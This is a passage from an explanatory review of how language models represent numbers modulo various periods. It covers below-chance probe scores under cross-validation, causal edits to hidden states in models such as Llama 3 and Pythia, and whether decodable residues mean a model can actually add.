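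The circular probe can also be too restrictive. When Sun and colleagues moved from simple sums to the intermediate steps of word problems, logistic regression and the neural network still reached about 92 per cent accuracy, but the circular probe levelled off at around 85 per cent. Some of the information about the digit probably lay outside the single plane that a circular probe can use.

### Scores below chance

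For GPT-2 XL, κ at T = 7 is −12.8 per cent, an accuracy of 3.3 per cent. The probe was right for about 27 of the model's 819 single-token numbers, nine standard errors below the roughly 117 expected from random guessing. Five other models in the same survey have κ between −7.1 and −10.2 per cent at T = 7.

Sampling error can't produce such scores, although Fu and colleagues describe them as chance. Görgen and colleagues warn that when accuracies come from cross-validation, the usual binomial test gives too many significant results, both above and below chance. That is a good reason to distrust a gap of two or three standard errors, but hardly a reason to distrust a gap of nine that recurs in several models.

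The two explanations below are hypotheses about why the scores are negative, derived from the arithmetic of residues without inspecting these models' vectors.

### Derivation 1: similar numbers have different residues

Suppose a probe has learned nothing about residues modulo 7 and classifies a new number by its resemblance to the training numbers. The embedding of 347 probably resembles those of 346, 357 and 247, each of which differs from 347 in one digit and has a different residue.

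Changing one of a number's last three digits changes its residue modulo 7 unless the digit changes by 7. Changing the units, tens or hundreds digit by k changes the number by k, 10k or 100k. Since 7 shares no factor with 10 or 100, the residue stays the same only if k is 7 or −7. Only the digits 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 can change by 7.

If we write every number with three digits, each has 27 neighbours that differ in one digit. On average, only 1.8 of these have the same residue modulo 7, or 6.7 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent of all numbers. A probe that copied the residue of a random one-digit neighbour would therefore have a κ of −8.9. The same count for the other moduli gives:

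| T | One-digit neighbours with the same residue | κ from copying a neighbour | κ of the probe on GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.5% | 63.0 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 26.7% | −10.0 | −10.4 |
| 4 | 54.1% | 38.8 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 70.4% | 63.0 | 98.4 |
| 6 | 20.7% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 6.7% | −8.9 | −12.8 |
| 8 | 22.2% | 11.1 | 32.0 |
| 9 | 2.2% | −10.0 | −8.7 |
| 10 | 66.7% | 63.0 | 99.4 |

This crude rule predicts the right sign for all nine moduli and comes close to the actual values for 3, 6 and 9. At T = 7 the probe scores even lower than the rule predicts. This would make sense if 347 resembles 348 more than 340, because numbers that differ by a small amount in one digit never share a residue modulo 7. If the probe always gave a number the residue of such a neighbour, κ would be −16.7, the lowest possible value.

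The rule fails where a model does encode the residue, as Llama 3 8B does for T = 3.

*Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data* (Kowalczyk, 2007) studies an extreme form of this situation, called "anti-learning". In its synthetic data, two examples with opposite labels are more alike than two distinct examples with the same label. Kowalczyk proved that a broad family of classifiers then misclassifies every example whose type was not in the training set. The effect disappeared with large training sets, which contain every type. It also occurred in real data on gene activity in cancer patients. Kowalczyk and Chapelle, in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, conclude that anti-learning is a property of the data and distinct from overfitting.

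### Derivation 2: training and held-out means move apart

The other derivation concerns how cross-validation splits a fixed set of numbers. Let μ_r be the mean vector of all numbers with residue r, and split these numbers into a training part and a held-out part. The two parts together must average to μ_r, so

held-out mean − μ_r = −(n_train / n_test) × (training mean − μ_r),

where n_train and n_test are the numbers of vectors in each part. In tenfold cross-validation, the held-out mean lies nine times as far from μ_r as the training mean does, in the opposite direction. If two classes have the same mean overall, any difference between their training means has the opposite sign among the held-out numbers.

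A small example has four even numbers at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line and four odd numbers at the same positions, so both class means are 0. If we hold out the even number at 3 and the odd number at −1, the training means are −1 for even and 1/3 for odd. A classifier that picks the nearer mean gets both held-out numbers wrong. Over all 16 ways to hold out one number from each class, its accuracy is only 25 per cent.

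With shuffled labels, the overall class means would differ slightly by accident, and these differences would cancel the effect on average. But residues modulo 7 are much more balanced than shuffled labels. From 0 to 999, the average number in each residue class is between 497 and 502, whereas with shuffled labels it would typically be about 22 away from the overall average. Each residue class also contains either 14 or 15 of the 100 numbers with a given digit in a given place. The class means therefore nearly coincide for a probe that relies on size or on separate digits.

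Suppose the test set contains ten of the 100 numbers ending in 7. The residue most common among the other 90 tends to be the least common among the ten. If the probe learned to associate the digit 7 with that residue, it will do worse than guessing on the test set. The two derivations are closely related, because the even spread of residues over digits is also why similar numbers tend to have different residues.

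Görgen and colleagues describe the same problem in an experiment with two conditions, A and B. A comes first in two of the four runs and B comes first in the other two. They suppose that the measurements depend only on the order, so a classifier should be right half the time. But when it trains on three runs and predicts the fourth, it gets every prediction wrong, because leaving out one run unbalances the order in the other three. In a residue probe, the digits correspond to the order and the residues to the conditions.

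The exclusive-or problem also has this balance. Its output is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so each value of each input occurs equally often with each output. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, point out that a model trained on three of the four cases always gets the fourth wrong. They also combined several exclusive-ors into datasets of 256 examples. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, scored 0 per cent on these when they held out one example at a time. A neural network scored above 90 per cent in cross-validation with few folds, but well below 50 per cent with many.

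*Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) showed that below-chance scores are also common when a real difference is small and data are scarce. A blog post about the paper, *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016), works through a case with twelve examples in each of two classes. In one fold, holding out four examples per class reverses the order of the class means, and the classifier gets only one of the eight predictions right. The post advises reading such results as a sign of poor performance and looking for errors in the analysis.

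Unequal class sizes in the training set can add to the effect. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, note that holding out a member of one class makes that class slightly rarer in training, and classifiers tend to favour common classes. On random data with one example held out at a time, their logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Keeping the class proportions identical in every fold solved the problem.

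This can only partly explain the result for GPT-2 XL. With 1,000 numbers in ten random folds, a probe that ignored the vectors and always predicted the most common training residue would be right about 10 per cent of the time for T = 7, but the actual accuracy is 3.3 per cent. Equalising the class proportions also doesn't balance the digits within each class.

### How to test a negative score

The most direct test needs no language model. A researcher could represent each number from 0 to 999 only by its three digits, with a separate coordinate for each digit in each place, and train the usual probe for T = 7 with the usual folds. If κ is near −10, the balance of digits and residues is enough to produce the negative scores. Shuffling the residues would destroy that balance, so κ should then return to about zero.

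Holding out blocks of 70 consecutive integers would also help, because each block contains every combination of last digit and residue modulo 7 exactly once. The last digit would stay balanced in both the training and the test set, so a negative score that came from the last digit should shrink. It might not disappear, because the tens and hundreds digits would remain unbalanced.

The scores for longer numbers fit both derivations. For numbers up to 999,999, κ at T = 7 lies between −1.8 and 2.7 in all seven models. If Fu and colleagues drew a random sample from this range, the sample was not exactly balanced to begin with, and few numbers had one-digit neighbours in the training set. However, these probes also used hidden states instead of embeddings, which may explain some of the difference.

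Kowalczyk's remedy for anti-learning is to reverse the classifier. This can work well with two classes, because a classifier that is always wrong becomes one that is always right. With seven classes, it does little better than chance. If the probe's prediction for GPT-2 XL is wrong 96.7 per cent of the time, a researcher can rule out the predicted residue and guess among the other six, which gives an accuracy of 16.1 per cent and a κ of 2.1. A strongly negative κ at T = 7 therefore suggests that the embeddings encode something systematic about numbers, such as their digits or size, but it isn't a sign that they encode the residue.

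## Whether the model uses the residue the probe finds

Several groups have edited a model's hidden state partway through a run to test whether the model uses the last digit that a probe reads from that state. The edits produce the predicted answer far more often than chance, but they also often fail, and it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from the model and how much from the edit.

### Why a readable residue may go unused

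Later layers use a hidden state h by taking dot products with it. An MLP neuron, for example, first computes g · h, where g is its learned weight vector. If an edit adds a vector d to h, the neuron's input changes by g · d. When d is nearly perpendicular to all the later weights that affect the answer, the edit barely changes the answer. A probe could perfectly decode a residue stored only along such directions, even though the residue would have almost no effect on the answer. The probe can't detect this because it is trained only on hidden states and their labels, without the weights of later layers.

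Even if the model uses the residue, the probe's weights may not show accurately where the model represents it. Suppose the activations for even numbers have mean (1, 0) and those for odd numbers have mean (−1, 0), and within each class the two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Only the first coordinate differs on average between the classes, but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first.

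If a researcher moves the even mean along the probe's weights until its score equals that of the odd mean, the point ends up at (−0.22, 0.98). The probe scores this point like a typical odd number, but a later layer that reads only the first coordinate receives −0.22 instead of −1. The edit also changes the second coordinate unnecessarily. The researcher would have to push further along the probe's weights to get a clear response from that layer.

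### Erasing, shifting and swapping

Erasure removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse. For a single direction w of length one, the edit is

h ← h − (w · h)w,

which sets the component of h along w to zero. Erasing the last digit can mean removing all nine directions along which the ten class means differ. By the LEACE theorem, no linear probe trained on a convex loss can then beat a constant guess. If the model needs the last digit for 347 + 285, its answer should then be about the right size but often have the wrong last digit.

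*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made it standard to use erasure alongside probing. In one experiment, the researchers erased part-of-speech information from a language model's vectors, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. Across the properties they tested, high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used that property to predict words.

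If the model uses a residue, erasing it should lower performance, but many other kinds of damage do that too. Researchers therefore compare erasure with removing the same number of random directions. Even then, making the ten class means for T = 10 coincide also makes those for T = 2 and T = 5 coincide, so we can't tell from a drop in performance which of the three residues the model needed.

Shifting tests a more specific prediction. The researcher moves the hidden state along the probe's directions until it encodes another residue, such as 2 instead of 7, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Random damage to the hidden state would rarely produce that particular wrong answer.

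In a swap, the new values come from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, giving hidden states h and h′, and replaces only the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace:

h ← h + RRᵀ(h′ − h).

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The model itself produced the values swapped into the subspace, so their size is typical for the model. Distributed alignment search, a common way to choose R, freezes the model and adjusts R until the swaps produce the predicted answers. This selects directions that control the output. Researchers can then check how far they overlap with the probe's directions, which are selected to predict a label.

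### Editing the last digit

Gould and colleagues shifted residues modulo 10 in Pythia-1.4B, where they had found a successor head that turns "fifth" into "sixth". They took the vector v that the first MLP computes for "fifth" and edited it to

v − k f₅ + k f₇,

where f₅ and f₇ are directions associated with the residues 5 and 7. The size k is the length of v along f₅, doubled for months. The edited vector should act like "seventh", so the head should favour "eighth" over the other ordinals.

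Gould and colleagues found the directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that break each vector down into a few active features, rather than with the linear probe. The probe's weights for each residue had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the matching direction, or an angle of about 45 degrees. The two methods found something related, but an edit along the probe's own weights might have worked less well.

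When the target digit was larger than the original, the edit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. It worked much less often when the target was smaller, because the head is biased towards later items in a sequence. For two thirds of the smaller targets in the twenties, the result was ten too high. The last digit was still the intended one, so these cases support the view that the head uses residues modulo 10. They also show that the head uses other information about numbers, which the edit did not change.

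The probe assigned ten of the twelve months to the right residue, but edits for months worked only about half the time, even for larger targets. Edits for days of the week and letters didn't work at all.

A second experiment in the same paper shows this gap more directly. Gould and colleagues learned a linear way to split a token's vector into its position in a sequence and the sequence it belongs to. They then combined the position of one token with the sequence of another, for example "II" with "January" to get "February". A decoder identified the intended token for every held-out pair, while the successor head gave the right next token for 90 per cent. With Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, the decoder failed only for I, V and X, which are also letters, but the head was right 12.5 per cent of the time. These combined vectors contained the right position in a form that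 the decoder could read but the head mostly could not.

These tests apply the head's weights directly to the edited vector and leave out the rest of the model, so they show only what the head does with the residue. There is separate evidence that the head matters in ordinary text. In 64 passages where the next token continued a numbered list, removing the head's direct contribution to the output lowered the correct token's score more than removing any other head's contribution did.

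Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", reversed the hidden state of 375 at layer 3 along the two directions of the circular probe for one digit, and let the rest of the model run. This reversal is half a turn around a circle of ten digits, which adds 5 modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. They did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

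| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Close to it | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

"Close" means off by no more than one step of the edited digit, such as 315 or 335 instead of 325. The last column is the share of random numbers from 0 to 999 that would pass this test. Compared with that baseline, 47 per cent is only a moderate success for the hundreds digit, while 50 per cent is a strong one for the units digit. An edit that treated the number's size as a position along a line gave the exact result less than 1 per cent of the time.

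Parity could explain why so many answers are close but not exact. Changing a last digit from 7 to 2 also changes the number from odd to even. But the circular probe was trained only on a wave of period 10, so its two directions may not include the model's separate code for parity. After the edit, the circle would then represent 2 while the parity code still represented an odd number. The odd digits closest to 2 are 1 and 3, so the answer would be off by one. Levy and Geva didn't test this, but if this explanation is right, reversing the parity direction as well should raise the share of exact answers.

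Swapping neuron activity between sums gives higher success rates. *Modular Arithmetic* identifies neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place, such as the 7 and 1 in the units place of 347 + 231. The researchers copied the activity of these neurons from one sum to another. Copying the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the model's top answer to the predicted one in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, down to 7.5 per cent for the tens digit in subtraction.

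For the units digit, this is evidence that the model computes the sum's residue modulo 10 partly independently of the other digits. It doesn't show very precisely where this happens, because the three groups of neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B together make up about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer. The prompts also contained no carries, which would have linked the digits.

### Months that turn into numbers

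*Arithmetic in the Wild* has the most detailed causal account of residues in a language model. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Months also form a circle in the model's hidden states, but the model doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round it from August, though in principle it could.

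Swap experiments show that the model does the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before that layer's MLP, the researchers could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, and the answer changed as predicted more than 90 per cent of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but swapping the result worked. For months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, swapping the result gave the predicted answer in 85 to 98 per cent of held-out pairs.

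To find out what form the result took, the researchers moved it from a month question into an addition prompt. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model then output the sum, such as 14, or sometimes the sum plus 100. It never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

Probes for a circle of months support the same conclusion. They find the circle at the token for the starting month, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, by which time the sum is already there. The search covered only the five main directions of variation, so it could have missed a faint circle at layer 18. Together with the swaps, however, the result is good evidence that layer 18 doesn't compute with the circle. A researcher who had probed only the starting month would have found a clear circle and could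 easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model gets its answer.

The next experiment used the researchers' probes for a + b, which represent the sum as a point on a circle for each period T. To change the sum to a target n, the researchers moved the hidden state until the point had the angle

θ = 2πn/T

and α times its original distance from the centre. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Steering it to 6 means setting the angle to 0 degrees for T = 2, 72 degrees for T = 5 and 216 degrees for T = 10. The model should then answer June instead of July. For months and hours, the researchers also edited the periods 20 and 50.

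On average, the steered answers followed the targets in all four tasks, although the probes had not been trained on questions about months, weekdays or hours. But this required an α of 10, which moved each point to ten times its original distance from the centre. Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

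The weekday results were the messiest. Swaps suggested that the model counts Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The two results are compatible if only the last digit matters here. If Monday is 5, the following Saturday is 10 and the next Monday is 12. The weekday edits used periods 2, 5 and 10, and for each of these periods, 10 has the same residue as 0, and 12 the same as 2.

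The researchers also found that 28 of the neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent, write to the subspace holding the sum. They fall into groups that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes along the probe directions for its own period. The table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers set neurons in this layer to zero. For the three calendar and clock tasks, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

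| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 neurons | With only these 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

This result doesn't depend on enlarged circles. Two of the neurons deal with parity, and removing just these two makes the model give more probability to the months next to the correct one, which have the wrong parity. This is the error we would expect if the model uses the sum modulo 2 to choose between neighbouring answers.

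### What the partial success rates mean

A low success rate could mean that the model makes little use of the residue, or that the edit missed other copies of it. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have a second representation of the number, or that some information has left the number's position before layer 3. In either case, later layers would receive the old digit from one source and the new digit from another. Editing several layers at once would help to test this, because an edit at layer 1 might change a copy that the edit at layer 3 missed.

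The tenfold scaling was most likely needed because the probe directions are imprecise. In the same layer of the same model, swaps at natural strength changed the answer as predicted at least 85 per cent of the time, so the later layers respond well to ordinary changes in the sum. The probe directions overlap substantially with the subspace used for the swaps, but they were trained to predict sines and cosines, not to control the answer. A large change along a slightly wrong direction can make up for the error, as in the example with even and odd numbers.

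Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch with a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. They split the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B into features and removed groups of equal size. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped the answer between "True" and "False" in 6 per cent of cases. The figure was up to 27 per cent for features that ranked high in both weight and sensitivity, and 1 per cent for random features. The features a probe weights heavily can thus include some that affect the model's answer and many that hardly affect it.

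Another weakness of the enlarged edits is that they move the hidden state to values it never takes in normal use, so a response to them shows only that later layers can react to these directions. I would not dismiss the steering results for this reason, because an edit that only disrupted the model would not produce June for a target of 6 and July for 7. But they are weaker evidence than the swaps of what the model does in an ordinary run.

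A test that checks only the next token can wrongly suggest that the model ignores a direction it uses for later tokens. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They found 22 directions that control two-digit answers. The output layer uses nine of them to choose the next digit. It doesn't use the other 13 for that choice, but they still identify the number. When the researchers swapped these 13 between numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, the first digit stayed the same, but the second digit changed to match the other number in 77.6 per cent of cases.

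The importance of periodic patterns also differs between models. Juan and colleagues kept only the 11 directions in their subspace that best matched waves. These accounted for 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B but 23 per cent in Gemma. The detailed findings about addition in Llama may therefore not apply to other models, even if probes find the same residues in them.

An intervention that fails completely also needs cautious interpretation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried to change whether a model carries a 1 by shifting its hidden state along a probe's direction. The test used 73 arithmetic problems, with equal-sized shifts in three random directions as controls. Shifting along the probe's direction did not control the answer, although the probe could decode the carry. The paper limits its conclusion to edits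 of one token at one layer and doesn't claim that the model never uses the carry information.

### Decodable quantities with little effect

In some small models, researchers know enough about the task to say more about what goes unused. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers on a task that includes finding residues. Given a number N, a base B and a place D, the model must output the digit of N in that place:

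⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B.

When D is 0, the answer is N mod B. The models were right on 99.83 per cent of held-out combinations of N and B.

The formula suggests that a model first computes the quotient N/Bᴰ and then takes the remainder. Linear probes at the token for D recovered the quotient with an R² of 0.96, which seemed to confirm this. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions receive from that token through attention with what those positions would receive in another prompt. If the answer positions received the quotient this way, changing N or B in the other prompt should have changed the answer, but it never did. Changing D switched the answer to that of the other prompt in 99.84 per cent of cases.

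The answer positions therefore received the place D from this token and did not use the quotient there. A wider search found that N, B and D reach the answer positions by mostly separate routes and combine only late. Probes could also decode much of the quotient from untrained networks, which is another sign that its presence is weak evidence about the method.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something similar in models that learn to close nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was, but erasing this information from the hidden state did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when a random link was blocked. However,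 further edits showed that the decodable directions help determine where the model attends, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) used erasure on a small model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88 per cent accuracy, but removing the directions they found harmed the model's performance no more than removing random directions. This is weaker evidence than the swaps by Darade and Thorat, because removing one direction from a 512-coordinate vector can leave the same information readable along others. Training a new probe after the erasure would show whether any of that information remained.

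The evidence that models use residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 is stronger than for these quantities, since editing those residues has changed answers in specific, predicted ways. But the residue edits described here all involve decimal digits or periods that divide 100, so they don't show whether Llama 3 8B uses the residue modulo 3, which a probe can read from its embeddings almost perfectly. A researcher could test this by giving the model "347 + 0 =" and shifting the residue modulo 3 from 2 to 0 without changing the last digit. If the model uses this residue to identify the number, it should sometimes answer with a multiple of 3 that ends in 7, such as 357. If it still answers 347, the researcher could try the same edit on a question about whether 347 is divisible by 3.

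## Whether decodable residues amount to knowing arithmetic

A model can use the last digits of numbers and still be bad at sums, so whether models with decodable residues can also add is a separate question. Fu and colleagues treat linearly separable residues as functional structure, unlike Fourier spikes, which a model can learn just from how often each number occurs. Barman and colleagues argue that a model can represent numbers well without learning the rule for adding them.

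### Learning to add after pretraining

Fu and colleagues tested whether residues help a model learn addition. They fine-tuned both the Transformer they had trained on ordinary text and the one trained on randomly resampled numbers to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers. On 5,000 test sums, the model trained on ordinary text improved much faster in both tasks. Fourier spikes can't explain the difference, because both models have them.

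But the two models differ in much more than their residues, because resampling removed all information about a number, including its size, except its frequency. The training text presumably included worked sums, and resampling would have turned "12 + 7 = 19" into something like "3 + 200 = 15". The model trained on resampled text had learned that the surrounding text doesn't help predict a number, and it had to unlearn this before it could add. A model that encoded the sizes of numbers but not their last digits would probably also have outperformed it.

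In a cleaner test, researchers would erase the last digit from the embeddings of one copy of the ordinary model and remove nine random directions from the embeddings of another. If only the copy without last digits learned slowly, the residues would be the likely reason for the faster learning.

Decodable residues in the embeddings may help a model learn addition, but they aren't necessary, since one of the models that Fu and colleagues trained on single-token sums learned to add without them.

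### From numerals to words

Gould and colleagues trained a probe on numerals, and it was right for 94 of 102 tokens like "twelve" and "February". If residues were only a trace of how numbers are written, it should have failed on these words. Some of the tokens are the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, so they amount to fewer than 102 separate tests, but the result is still far above chance.

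Levy and Geva tested their circular digit probes for Llama 3 8B on the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6 per cent, or 35 of the 51 words, at layer 14. This figure is probably a little too high because it is the best of many layers on a small test set, but guessing would get about one word right.

Gould and colleagues use a linear method to find a token's position in a sequence. They also tried it on words that don't belong to any sequence, and got 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week". They describe these tests as informal, so there may have been failures they don't list.

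These results are good evidence that the vectors encode something about quantity as well as spelling. But knowing that "twelve" and "12" name the same number is closer to vocabulary than to arithmetic. A child can know this long before they can work out 12 + 7. A language model could learn it without adding anything, because the two tokens appear in similar contexts.

### Mistakes in single digits

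A model's mistakes link its number representations to its arithmetic more directly. Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of errors affected only one digit of the answer. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831. If it represented the total as a position along a line, we would expect mostly near misses like 831.

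The model also made digit-wise errors when choosing the larger of two numbers that differ in a single digit. It was wrong for 6 per cent of pairs that differ in the units, 3 per cent in the tens and 8 per cent in the hundreds. It was no better at comparing numbers several hundred apart than numbers a few units apart. GPT-4o's errors on sums of 15 numbers followed the same pattern of multiples of ten.

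Memorisation can't explain the correct answers. Levy and Geva report that Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are around 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than any training set could contain. The model must have some method that works on new problems. Its errors suggest that this method treats digits separately, but they don't show what the method is, since a student who adds in columns and forgets a carry also gets one digit wrong.

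### Training a model on the geometry

If residues are part of how a model calculates, improving them should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", using offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less (here 6 + 4 = 10), but its overall accuracy was 36.3 per cent.

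They froze the model and added a small set of trainable weights to one early layer. The training target was a set of circles at layer 18, which they located with probes trained on ordinary addition. There were circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and for the offset. On the circle of period T, the value v should lie at the angle 2πv/T. The main part of the loss measures how far the average position of each value is from its target:

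L = average over v of |m(v) − t(v)|² / r₀²,

where m(v) is the average over all prompts with the value v, t(v) is the target, and r₀² is the variance of these averages in the original model. Another term controls how widely individual prompts scatter around their average. The loss doesn't depend on the model's answer at all.

Todd and colleagues repeated the experiment on text wrapped to a fixed line width, where the model has to predict the next line break. This time the target was a helix that tracks the number of characters since the last break. For comparison, they also trained the model on the correct outputs in the usual way.

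| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on months | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on the geometry | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Trained on correct outputs | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
| Original, with the trained geometry copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 characters |

On questions about months, training on the geometry worked as well as training on the answers. Both kinds of training used only questions whose sum was at most 24, while the test included sums up to 96. Training on the answers also made the circles for the sum fit an ideal circle better. R² rose by 0.23 on average for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for other periods.

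This is the strongest evidence that representing residues better goes together with better arithmetic. But the targets contain only residues, so two values with the same remainder modulo 20 have the same target on every circle. Offsets of 3 and 23 share their targets, for example, yet 3 months after January is April and 23 months after January is December. To tell such offsets apart, the model needs information that the targets don't contain.

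The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the view that better circles alone explain the result. Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, but this raised its accuracy on months by only one percentage point. Copying instead the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on residues therefore also changed something else that the original model needed to give better answers. The case for residues would be stronger if the same training with circles of period 7 or 11 had no benefit.

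### Correct sums without a readable last digit

The evidence that decodable residues don't amount to knowing arithmetic comes mainly from Barman and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 50,000 addition problems with numbers of up to 15 digits, then tested it on new problems of the same lengths and on longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They did the same with the version described earlier, which has numerical codes and extra training goals.

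| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | Probe for last digit of sum | Up to 15 digits | 16–17 digits | 18–19 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7% | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| With codes and extra goals | 84.8% | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model seems to add well without a readable last digit. With the extra training, the last digit is readable, but the model still fails on numbers a few digits longer than those it trained on. Taken at face value, these results show that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence at addition.

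But the probe used operands from 0 to 999, while the addition test used operands of up to 15 digits. Even if every length was equally common in the test, only 4 per cent of the problems had two operands of three digits or fewer. The overall accuracy of 94.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the model was on sums in the probe's range, although short sums are usually easier.

If the model gets short sums right, the hidden state in its last layer must determine the last digit of the answer, because the whole answer is a single token, such as 632 for 347 + 285. Only for four-digit sums, about half of the probe's dataset, can the model compute the last digit later, when it predicts the next token. A probe that was perfect on the one-token sums and guessed on the rest would be right 55 per cent of the time.

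The actual score of 12.7 per cent is so much lower that the probe either read a layer where the model had not yet computed the sum or couldn't decode the form in which the model stored it. Barman and colleagues don't state which layer they probed.

The circular form of the probe seems to explain only a little of the low score for the sum's last digit. If the probes for the sum's parity (62.5 per cent right) and its residue modulo 5 (25.4 per cent) made independent errors, combining them would give the right last digit about 16 per cent of the time. A more likely explanation is that the probe read too early a layer, since Sun and colleagues could read the first digit of a sum reliably only in the last few layers of Gemma 2 2B. Until someone repeats the probe at every layer, the low score is weak evidence that a model can add without representing the sum's last digit.

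### A readable last digit without long addition

The model with extra training does fail on longer numbers, but the probe again used numbers of at most three digits. The probe therefore doesn't show whether the last digit is still readable when the operands have 18 digits. The model might lose that residue at that length, or keep it and fail at another step.

Counting only perfect answers may also make the failure look more complete than it is. A model that got each digit of a 19-digit answer right 84.8 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole answer right only 4 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 0.1 per cent is worse than that, but it is what we would expect from a model that gets about 70 per cent of the digits right.

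In another experiment, Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got no sums right with numbers three or four digits longer. When they marked each digit with its place in the number, accuracy on those sums rose to 34.2 per cent. The markers contain no information about how to carry or add two digits, so the model may already have been able to add digits but not to match up the right ones.

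Barman and colleagues instead attribute most of the result to the way the markers restrict how the model can extend its training examples to new cases. The two interpretations are compatible, and both allow residues to contribute. Under either interpretation, though, residues alone aren't enough, because a model that can add 7 and 5 modulo 10 still has to identify which 7 and which 5 to add. Barman and colleagues conclude only that better internal access to numerical information is not sufficient for reliable addition of longer numbers, and they acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate representing a long number from applying the rule to it.

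### Plus and quus

Barman and colleagues also have a philosophical reason not to infer a rule from correct answers. It comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

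By that rule, the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, so those sums don't show that the person meant addition by "plus". The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but asks what makes it true that the person meant addition.

One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. Barman and colleagues answer that this only moves the problem, because we can then ask what makes it a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". Kripke's own solution is that a community of speakers corrects its members, and an answer is right if it survives that correction. Barman and colleagues object that a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements.

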